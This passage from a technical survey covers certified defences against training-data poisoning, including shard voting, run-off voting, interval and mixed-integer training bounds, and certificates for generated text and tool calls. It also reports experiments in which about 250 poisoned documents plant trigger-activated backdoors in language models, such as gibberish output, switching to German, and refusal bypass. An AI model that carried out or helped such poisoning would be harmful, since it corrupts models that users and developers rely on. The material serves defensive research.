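A replacement counts as two changes, so a certificate for 15 changes covers only seven replacements. It does cover 15 changed labels, because relabelling an image leaves its pixel total, and therefore its shard, unchanged.

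The developer can count the votes using data that may already be poisoned. The certificate covers every dataset within 15 changes of the one at hand, so if an adversary has made up to 15 changes, the clean data would have given the same prediction. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, the vote also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. For backdoors, the developer has to count the votes on the message with the trigger in it.

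Suppose the developer of the spam filter splits the 1,000 messages into 50 shards of about 20. The 20 poisoned messages with the supplier's address fall in at most 20 shards, so they cannot change the decision on the supplier's next message if at least 46 of the 50 models agree on it. However, the supplier's two honest messages fall in at most two shards, so the other models have to classify its mail by other features.

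### Smaller shards, weaker models

A vote among S models can certify at most S/2 changes. If each shard contains s examples, the certified share of poisoned examples is therefore at most 1/(2s), or 0.05% for shards of 1,000. Smaller shards raise this limit but give each model less training data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 images). The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

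| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |

Voting recovers much of the lost accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 more shards still make the median certificate worse. The method works even less well on sparse data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that learn from both items and the links between them. With more than about 30 shards of links, plain voting becomes less accurate than a model that ignores the links. When both labels and links may be poisoned, only about 10 shards are usable, and almost no predictions can be certified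 against even one change.

The trade-off is much milder if the adversary can change only labels. Every model can then use features learned without labels from all the images, and the shards divide only the labels. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this raises the accuracy of the vote from 45% to 89%, and half of the test images are certified against 392 changed labels.

In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi gave each model a single label. They sorted the MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7 into two clusters without using the labels. Each label then counts as one vote on which cluster contains which digit. This classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 changed labels, or 46% of the total.

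### Random subsets, overlapping shards and run-offs

In bagging, each model trains on a random subset of the data, and the subsets may overlap. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated that certifying a prediction against k replaced examples requires a vote gap, as a share of the votes, of at least twice the probability that a random subset contains one of them. With 60,000 examples, subsets of 50 and 200 changed labels, about 15.4% of random subsets contain a changed label, compared with up to 16.7% of disjoint shards, so bagging can certify a slightly closer vote. Bagging also counts a replacement as one change instead of two.

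These figures assume a vote over every possible subset, which is infeasible to compute. The developer instead trains a limited number of models and estimates the vote, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues compared published results on CIFAR-10 and found that voting over disjoint shards certified over 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples, while bagging certified under 40%, though the threat models differed slightly.

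Wang and colleagues' own method, finite aggregation, overlaps the shards in a fixed pattern. It splits the data into Sd small parts and gives each part to d of Sd models, so each model still trains on 1/S of the data. One poisoned example reaches d models. A plain certificate counts every poisoned example as taking a vote from the leader, but the d models rarely all vote for the leader. Suppose d = 4, and of the four models that use a certain part, two vote for the leader, one for the runner-up and one for another class. Poison in that part can close the gap between the leader and the runner-up by at most 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes, instead of the 8 possible if all four voted for the leader. The certificate covers the worst case, in which the adversary poisons the parts where it can do the most damage. The method requires d times as much training.

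*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improved the vote without training more models. The two classes with the most votes go into a second round, where each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. In the example with 62 votes to 30, suppose the other eight models all score the leader above the runner-up. The leader then wins the run-off 70 to 30, and this result can withstand 19 changed votes instead of 15.

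The certificate also has to cover other ways an adversary could change the prediction. The adversary could lift two other classes above the leader in the first round, eliminating it, or get a weaker opponent into the run-off by taking votes from the runner-up. Rezaei and colleagues bound the number of changes each route requires and use the smallest bound. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy on clean data because it counts models that did not favour either finalist. It has no effect when there are only two classes, as in spam filtering.

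The table compares the certified accuracy that Rezaei and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards. In the last two rows, each shard has several models trained with different random seeds, and the method averages their scores before the vote.

| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Plain vote with run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 21.3% |
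| Finite aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| 16 models per shard with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| 32 models per shard with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The run-off is the most efficient option, since it adds two or three points with no extra training. The last row is by far the strongest result, but it needs confirmation, because going from 16 to 32 models per shard added 20 points at 20 changes, while doubling the number of models added less than one point in every other setting that Rezaei and colleagues report.

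Certified accuracy also understates how well a model would do against a single poisoned dataset, because it assumes a new budget for the adversary on each test image. Wang and colleagues calculated that, with one change to the CIFAR-10 data, the plain vote was certifiably right on 67.9% of test images taken separately, while its accuracy on the whole test set could not fall below 68.8%.

### Looking inside the shard models

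All these certificates assume that a single poisoned example can give a shard's model any output the adversary wants, which is far too pessimistic for many models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels in each shard the adversary would have to change to switch that shard's vote to each class. It then finds the combination of switches that changes the overall result with the fewest changed labels.

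Suppose models trained on 10 disjoint shards vote 8 to 2. The usual certificate covers two changed labels, because three, each in a different shard, could produce a tie. If switching any one of the eight majority models takes at least 40 changed labels, a tie takes at least 120, so the prediction holds for up to 119 changed labels.

On CIFAR-10, this analysis with 10 shards certified the median test image against up to 26.5% more changed labels than the usual certificate did with 1,000 shards. Training very many models, each on very little data, may therefore be unnecessary when only labels are at risk. The main results use an exact calculation for infinitely wide networks. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues must use looser bounds. The method does not cover inserted or altered inputs.

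### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how much poison any method could tolerate for a given test input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts the input's most likely label with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that if a learner trains on N examples, an adversary who knows the clean distribution can reduce its prediction to guesswork by changing on the order of N/n of them. If a prediction takes 1,000 examples to learn, a dataset of a million would tolerate only 1,000 poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

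The conjecture has to exclude learners that ignore the data and happen to be right. In the simplest version, swapping two labels throughout the training data must also swap them in the learner's predictions.

Wang and colleagues proved results that match the conjecture in three settings:

- **Naming clusters.** The learner can already sort inputs into c groups and has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of c examples, and an adversary can prevent it by changing on the order of N/c. The classifier for the digits 1 and 7 is close to this case with c = 2, which is why it tolerates so much poison.
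- **Pure memorization.** There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels. Both the number of examples needed and the share of poison tolerated depend on m in the same way as they do on c above.
- **Bell-shaped classes.** Each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. An input that is almost equally far from two class centres takes more examples to classify and less poison to get wrong.

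The reasoning behind the conjecture is that a learner has to tell apart situations that call for different predictions. If two distributions differ by δ in total variation distance, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart, and an adversary can make N examples from one look exactly like N examples from the other by changing about δN of them.

If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. When the leading class is ahead by a share Δ of the votes, voting over shards of n examples tolerates about ΔN/(2n) changes, which is within a constant factor of the conjectured limit if Δ is reasonably large. A developer can then strengthen the defence by finding a training method that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding standard image augmentation, in which models train on altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the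 models reached the same accuracy with half as much data, which allowed twice as many shards and roughly doubled the number of certified changes. On a set of German traffic signs, that number more than tripled.

The conjecture seems to fail when labels are noisy, at least if its constant must be the same for every task. Suppose 5,500 of 10,000 people label a newsletter spam. A learner needs about 165 labels to identify the majority view with 90% probability, so the conjectured limit is on the order of 60 changes. But a vote with one label per shard has a gap of 1,000 and certifies 499 changes. The discrepancy grows as the split gets closer to even, because telling two similar coins apart takes on the order of 1/δ² tosses, not 1/δ. The proof for bell-shaped classes has the same weakness, since it shows only that at least 1/δ examples are necessary. When labels are noisy, very small shards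 can therefore be the better choice, even if each shard's model is poor.

Suya and colleagues add that the conjecture concerns targeted attacks and overestimates how much an adversary can raise average error with a single poisoned dataset.

### Certifying generated text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split the fine-tuning data into shards, fine-tune a copy of the model on each, and have the copies vote on every token.

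The certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four tokens stay the same. If an adversary can change the second token, the copies will continue from different text, and the certificate for the fifth no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify the tokens in order and use the smallest certificate so far. If each of the first eight tokens is certified against k changes to the training data, the first stays the same under those changes, so the copies vote on the second after the same text, and so on up to the eighth.

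Stability means that the adversary cannot change any token in the model's output. It matters for text such as "add 2.3 g", where one different digit could ruin an experiment. But many changes of wording are harmless, so validity requires only that the adversary cannot make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

Suppose 20 copies vote on the next word after "mix the bleach with". To make "ammonia" win, the adversary has to overtake every other word, and its best strategy is to keep moving votes from whichever word currently leads:

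| Changes | water | cold | warm | ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The harmful word, "ammonia", wins only after five changes, so it is certified not to be the output after up to four. Comparing "ammonia" with just the leading word would certify this for only up to three changes. The stability certificate is zero because moving one vote from "water" to "cold" changes the output.

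For a longer harmful phrase, Ghitu and Wicker test each word in turn, assuming that the model has already produced the words before it, and again use the smallest certificate. This is cautious, since an adversary who wants the whole phrase has to win every vote, including the hardest. But validity covers only the phrases that the developer lists in advance, and a model could give the same dangerous advice in other words.

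Voting on every token is slow because all the copies have to wait for each result. In phrase-level voting, each copy generates several tokens on its own, and then the copies vote on the whole phrase. Five-token phrases reduce the computation for checking validity to about a fifth and give similar certificates. Longer phrases split the vote among many slightly different wordings, so the certificates get weaker.

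Multi-turn certificates consider many prompts together. Changing a few shards may alter the answer to any one prompt, but different prompts may require changes to different shards. An optimization program finds the largest number of prompts that one set of changes could affect, so at least the rest keep their answers. In one test with nine changes, this raised the share of prompts certified not to produce the harmful first token from 55% to 99%. This result needs checking, because the paper's formula contradicts its explanation of which shards an adversary can use.

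### Tool calls and chat models

Ghitu and Wicker's strongest certificates are for an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each. For the median request, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The maximum with 500 shards is 250, so the models voted almost unanimously on that request.

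They were also often wrong. The agent chose the correct tool for 67% of requests, up from 40% before fine-tuning, and a certificate does not identify which choices are mistakes. Certifying correctness requires stronger assumptions, such as those of Balcan and colleagues. The certificate also does not cover poison in the pretraining data, which could affect every vote because all 500 copies start from the same pretrained model.

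Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Enough processors working in parallel could remove the delay, but not the extra computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the copies share the rest of the network, which made responses about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes. Certificates that leave training unmodified do not require running many copies.

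The certificates for open-ended conversation were much weaker. Here Ghitu and Wicker used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They tested three models of one to four billion parameters with 20 shards each. With run-off voting, the average length of text certified as stable was:

| Model | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 tokens | 3.7 | 0.8 |
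| Gemma2-2B | 8.3 tokens | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 8.0 tokens | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The eight-token guarantee therefore holds against only one inserted or removed example. Validity was certified for more tokens, 20 to 25 against one change and eight or nine against nine changes.

Ghitu and Wicker trained the agent with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example responses, and conclude that this method is substantially more secure than preference optimization. Their results are consistent with this but do not isolate the effect of the training method, because the agent also had 25 times as many shards and only had to pick from a fixed list of tools. Agreement is much easier when picking from a list than in free text.

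They also tested the vote against an actual backdoor attack. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". In the three cases where a single model was most vulnerable, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 40–49% to below 6%. It also reduced the rate in every other case, although one of the three models had resisted the attack fairly well without voting.

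The certificates cannot explain this result. Poison that makes up 10% of the data almost certainly reaches all 20 shards, and 20 shards can certify at most 10 changes. Ghitu and Wicker kept the total amount of training equal, so the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each copy for only 250. Part of the explanation may be that the copies learned less of everything, including the backdoor. A comparison with a single model trained for 250 steps would show how much of the protection comes from the vote.

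## Certificates from tracking every parameter value training could reach

A developer who wants to certify an ordinary model, trained once on all the data, cannot retrain it on every dataset an adversary could have affected. If up to 20 of the spam filter's 1,000 messages may be poisoned, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible choices of which messages to remove. The developer can instead run training once on a set of parameter values rather than a single value. If the final set contains the result of every run the adversary could cause, no poisoned model can be worse than the worst model in the set.

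Let Θ be any set that contains M(D′) for every dataset D′ the adversary could produce, and let J measure the harm, such as the number of test errors. Then

max over D′ of J(M(D′)) ≤ max over θ in Θ of J(θ).

The right-hand side is usually larger, because Θ also contains parameters that no permitted dataset leads to. A method that makes Θ too large is still sound, but it is incomplete, meaning that it fails to prove some true guarantees.

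### Training with intervals

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. It gives each parameter an interval and updates these intervals alongside normal training. If the adversary can replace k examples in each batch, it works as follows:

1. Each interval starts as a single number, the parameter's initial value.
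2. For each example in the batch, the method computes the model's output with intervals in place of numbers. For instance, a weight between 1 and 2 times an input between −1 and 3 gives a product between −2 and 6. It then works backward through the network in the same way to get an interval for each component of the example's gradient.
3. To find the highest possible average gradient for a parameter, it drops the k examples with the lowest upper limits and replaces them with k gradients of the maximum size. It finds the lowest possible average in the same way.
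4. It updates the parameter's lower limit with the highest average gradient and the upper limit with the lowest, since training moves against the gradient.
5. After the last step, it computes the scores for a test input with the final intervals. If the lowest possible score for one class is above the highest possible score for every other, the prediction is certified.

Step 3 needs a maximum gradient size, so training has to clip each gradient component to a fixed range. Clipping is unnecessary if the adversary can only alter inputs slightly or change labels. In that case, the method finds how much such a change could raise each example's gradient and adds the k largest increases.

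The certified accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model the adversary could produce. To cover backdoor attacks, the developer also replaces the test input with an interval that contains every permitted trigger. This gives an upper bound on the attack success rate.

The budget k applies to each batch. With 100 batches and k = 1, the calculation allows for 100 poisoned examples, but only if each is in a different batch. An adversary with two examples might get both into the same batch, so the guarantee for the whole dataset covers only one poisoned example. Sosnin and colleagues point out that if poison is spread randomly over the batches, a developer can calculate how likely any batch is to exceed k and get a less conservative guarantee that holds with high probability.

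### One parameter by hand

Suppose gradients are clipped to between −1 and 1, each batch has 10 examples, one of them may be poisoned, and the learning rate is 0.1. The poisoned gradient can lie anywhere in a range of width 2, so it can change the step by up to 0.1 × 2/10 = 0.02. The interval of parameter values that training could reach widens by at least this much at every step, so after 100 steps its width is at least 2.

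The tracked range is usually much wider than the true range, because uncertainty about the parameter also makes the gradients of the clean examples uncertain. Suppose the loss is ½(θ−x)², every clean example is x = 0, and training starts at θ = 0. In a real run, the nine clean examples pull the parameter 9% of the way back to 0 at each step, while the poison pushes it by at most 0.01. These effects balance when the parameter is 0.01/0.09 = 0.11 from 0, so the true range is never wider than about 0.22.

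The interval calculation reverses this pull because it combines the highest parameter value with the lowest gradient, which belongs to the lowest parameter value. No actual run has both at once. The interval's width therefore grows by 9% plus 0.02 at each step, instead of shrinking by 9% before the poison acts. The width passes 2 after 27 steps. From then on, clipping limits the growth to 0.2 per step, and after 100 steps the interval is about 16.7 wide, or 75 times the true range.

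A larger batch dilutes the poison, which reduces the 0.02 but does not remove the 9% growth, so the bounds still loosen quickly with more steps or a higher learning rate.

The bounds also get looser as models grow. The method picks the worst poisoned examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real adversary must use the same examples for all of them, so the resulting box includes combinations of parameter values that no single poisoned dataset could produce. Each unit in a network also adds up the uncertainty from all its inputs, and later layers multiply it, so the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. Sosnin and colleagues reduce this by also tracking linear relationships between layers. This gave narrower intervals for deeper networks but sometimes wider ones for shallow, wide networks, so they compute both versions and keep the tighter bound.

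### What interval training has certified

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. For the last two, they first trained a network on data assumed to be clean, then fine-tuned only its final layers on data that might be poisoned.

| Task | Part trained with intervals | Batch size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use (2 million records) | network with one hidden layer of 50 units | 10,000 | useful error bounds even if every record may change slightly |
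| MNIST digits (60,000 images reduced to 32 features) | small classifier | 60,000 | certificates against changed labels, but weaker than those from voting |
| Detecting disease in retinal scans (97,477 images) | dense layer of 100 units | 6,000 | fine-tuning certifiably helps with up to about 600 wrong labels per batch |
| Predicting steering angles from road images (31,573 images) | dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | 10,000 | bounds on the angle with 300 slightly altered labels per batch |

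The batches are unusually large and training is short. The MNIST model took three steps, each on the whole dataset. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal. The method also works less well with more than two classes, because intervals give loose bounds on the usual loss function. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially in multi-class tasks.

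In the retinal task, half of each batch were scans from a disease class that might be mislabelled. The 600 wrong labels are 20% of these scans. Beyond that number, the certified accuracy falls below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so the developer can no longer be sure the new data is worth using. The method was much weaker against backdoors. Even with no poisoned training data, the certified accuracy fell below 50% if a trigger could change each pixel value by 0.009.

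On MNIST, voting over disjoint shards gave stronger certificates than Abstract Gradient Training at every number of changed labels. However, voting needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. Its training steps took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as normal ones on three of the tasks, and almost ten times as long on the retinal scans.

Sosnin and colleagues also ran simple attacks to see how close real damage came to the bounds. The poisoned models stayed within the bounds, as they must, but in the electricity task none came near them. Stronger attacks might have come closer, so these tests do not show how loose the bounds are.

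### Exact answers from mixed-integer programs

A tighter method must track which poison produced which parameters. Sosnin and colleagues did this in their 2025 extension by writing training as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the adversary changes the example and 0 if not. Other variables record whether each unit of the network is active, and equations link the parameters before and after each training step. A solver then finds the highest and lowest values each parameter can reach.

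They compared the methods on a toy problem with 128 points in two interlocking half-moons, a classifier with ten parameters, and an adversary who could change one label. The table shows the combined width of the ten parameters' final intervals.

| Method | Training steps analysed together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact program | 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
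| Exact program | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Linear approximation of the program | all 14 | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Exact program | all 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each step exactly removed less than half of the intervals' width. Most of the remaining excess disappeared when five steps were solved together. This fits the one-parameter example, where the error came from treating the parameter and its gradient as unrelated. Analysing all 14 steps at once gave the narrowest intervals and was faster than analysing them in groups of five.

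With only one changed label, retraining on all 128 possible datasets is an easy way to check the answer. Every limit the full program found matched a parameter value that some label change produced. A few predictions still lacked a certificate although no label change could alter them, because the ten exact intervals together form a box that includes corners training cannot reach.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (February 2026) removes the box by putting the test predictions into the same program as the training steps, so the solver maximizes the number of test errors directly. As it runs, the solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and an upper bound on the number of errors any attack could cause. If they become equal, the attack is optimal and the bound is an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still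 a sound certificate.

The paper's experiments all used a single linear layer and a limit of one hour per problem:

- On 100 half-moon points, the solver proved the optimum for up to five changed labels. There are already 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100.
- On 80 flower measurements from the Iris dataset, it analysed an adversary who could replace eight examples with arbitrary ones.
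- On 320 patient records, it found the attack on 50 labels that most increased the loss during training. This attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

Interval methods certified 0% accuracy in all the settings tested. The paper attributes this to the small datasets, in which each poisoned example has a large effect. Intervals need large batches, while the exact program can handle only a few hundred examples, so the two approaches are useful in almost opposite conditions. The exact program's answers, like interval certificates, hold for only one random seed.

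### Very wide networks and decision trees

For some models, a formula can give the result of training without tracking each step. As a neural network gets wider, its training becomes equivalent to a kernel method, which makes predictions by comparing a test input with every training example. It measures similarity with the neural tangent kernel, which is large when two inputs have similar gradients.

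*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) used this equivalence to certify networks for linked data against changes to the input features, including backdoors. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) extended the approach to changed labels and gave exact results for single predictions and whole test sets. Both methods rely on mixed-integer programs. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the label method can handle only a few hundred labelled examples.

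Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a case that needs no such program. With strong enough regularization, every training example gets the same weight whatever its label. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction is then the sign of

y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … + yₙQₙ,

where yᵢ is a training label and Qᵢ is the kernel's similarity between that example and the test input. The adversary's best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. Suppose six examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −2, for a total of 10. Flipping the largest reduces the total by 8, to 2, and flipping the next makes it negative. The prediction is therefore safe against exactly one changed label.

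This calculation is fast enough to run on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. A single model still had some certified accuracy with 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the data, whereas Levine and Feizi's vote certified nothing beyond 500. In a similar test on the digits 1 and 7, a single model still had almost 80% certified accuracy at the point where the best vote among models of the same type had fallen to zero. Splitting the data can therefore weaken a certificate when the model is already robust.

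The guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its output can differ from the kernel's by an amount of order (ln w)/√w. Ignoring constants, this is 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million. The CIFAR-10 network also had no nonlinear activation and used features that another network had learned without labels, so the result in effect certifies a linear classifier on trusted features.

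Decision trees are easier to track because training consists of a few choices instead of thousands of small updates. Antidote, the tool from the 13-point example, tracks every cut that could be the best one, along with an interval for each class's share of the examples. The bounds get looser with each level of the tree, so this approach works best for shallow trees. Antidote's certificates cover examples that an attacker added.

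### Adversaries who adapt during training

An adversary may watch the model as it learns and choose each poisoned example in response. With a fixed seed, Abstract Gradient Training and the exact program cover this case, because the adversary's choices produce one of the permitted datasets. But their guarantees apply to a fixed number of steps, and some models keep learning indefinitely, for example from users' ratings.

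*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) treats such training as a dynamical system. At each step, a new example z changes the parameters from θ to F(θ, z). With probability 1−η, z comes from the clean distribution. Otherwise, an adversary chooses it from a permitted set after seeing θ and everything that has happened so far. As under malicious noise, the adversary cannot choose which examples it controls. It aims to maximize the average loss over an unlimited number of steps.

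To bound this average, the developer chooses a function λ(θ) that estimates how much future damage the current parameters make possible. Suppose a number c satisfies

loss(θ) + E[λ(next θ)] − λ(θ) ≤ c

for every θ and every permitted poisoned example. Adding this up over T steps cancels all the λ terms except the first and last. Dividing by T then makes their effect vanish, so the long-run average loss is at most c. Any suitable λ gives a valid bound, and the developer searches for one that makes c small.

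In the earlier example of estimating a mean, half the clean data is at −1 and half at 1, 2% of the data is poisoned, and poisoned values must lie between −10 and 10. The learner moves its estimate 10% of the way toward each new value. With λ(θ) = 6.5θ², the calculation gives c = 0.25 for the squared error, so no adversary can push its long-run average above 0.25. Without poison, that average is about 0.05. An adversary who always sends 10 raises it to 0.19. One who adapts can raise it further by sending 10 when the estimate is positive and −10 when it is negative.

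Bose and colleagues tested mean estimation in 20 dimensions with a defence that adds random noise to each update. They tuned the size and direction of the noise on 10 normal distributions. On 50 new distributions, they report a much smaller error with the defence than without it. This is hard to reconcile with their own formula, where the noise only raises the certified error. An adversary could also base its choices on what the estimate would have been without the noise, and the noise would then only add to the error. The improvement may therefore depend on the particular attack they used.

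They also certified linear classifiers with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned. For images, they chose the learning rate and regularization using other pairs of classes, such as the digits 4 and 9, then tested on a new pair, such as 1 and 7. The attacks they tried always did less damage than the certificate allowed.

The preference-learning test used HelpSteer, a dataset of language-model responses that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which scores responses during language-model tuning. Poisoned ratings could make the reward model favour a political group or an unscientific claim. Bose and colleagues trained a linear reward model on features from BERT, an older language model. Badly chosen training settings led to high certified loss and high damage from actual attacks. Using the certificate to choose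 the settings reduced the certified loss. The guarantee covers the reward model's average loss, and they leave its extension to deep networks trained on human feedback for future work.

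## How many poisoned documents it takes to affect a language model

Existing certificates for language models cover small parts of training, such as fine-tuning or a linear reward model. For pretraining on billions of words from the web, the evidence comes from experiments. Earlier experiments assumed that the adversary controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share means more poison for larger models. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% of the usual amount of text is about 260 million tokens. If a backdoor needed that much, large models would be hard to poison.

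Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead.

### 250 documents at every size

They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the amount of clean text without changing the model. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions in the training data. Each combination was repeated with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

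Souly and colleagues used a harmless backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, they compared the perplexity of its continuations of 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably garbled.

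| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 in every row by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size with only 100. The backdoor also appeared after models had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

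Model size and the amount of text change together across the four rows, so larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples could hide some of the effect of dilution. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text avoid this problem and gave similar results, but they cover only a fourfold range.

### Batches and the order of the data

Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public checkpoints, from halfway through its original run so that they could study the details of training with less compute. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poison within a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth).

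When the density of poison within poisoned batches was held fixed, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and the clean batches in between made little difference. But when the poisoned batches were denser, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. A batch holds 1,024 examples, so about 1,000 poisoned ones are spread over two batches at 50% density and ten at 10%. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, though they did not test this directly. The effect of density would matter little for poison scattered over the web, since many poisoned examples would rarely land in the same batch.

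The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made little difference either. The researchers inserted fully poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 batches in the original run, holding the learning rate constant. In each case, the backdoor worked well after four poisoned batches. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, so the required number can differ a lot between set-ups even though it is nearly constant within one.

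Training on clean text after the poison weakens the backdoor. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text alone, and its success rate slowly fell. It fell faster for some arrangements of the poison than for others, but with only three arrangements to compare, they could not find a pattern.

### The same result in fine-tuning

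They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. In similar tests on GPT-3.5-turbo with the language-switching backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

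A formula fitted to the Llama results gives the success rate as about

0.86 × n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, this requires about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The required number therefore grows with n, but only as the logarithm of its logarithm. For the Pythia runs, the best fit did not depend on n at all. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

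Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. In GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. In the Llama runs, when all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. The finding that the number of poisoned examples determines attack success therefore applies to poison mixed randomly into the data.

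*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. This result comes from 161 fine-tuning runs of one 4-billion-parameter model, in which the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

### Larger models and harder behaviours

None of these pretraining experiments used a model larger than 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues studied only a narrow set of behaviours. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic later training.

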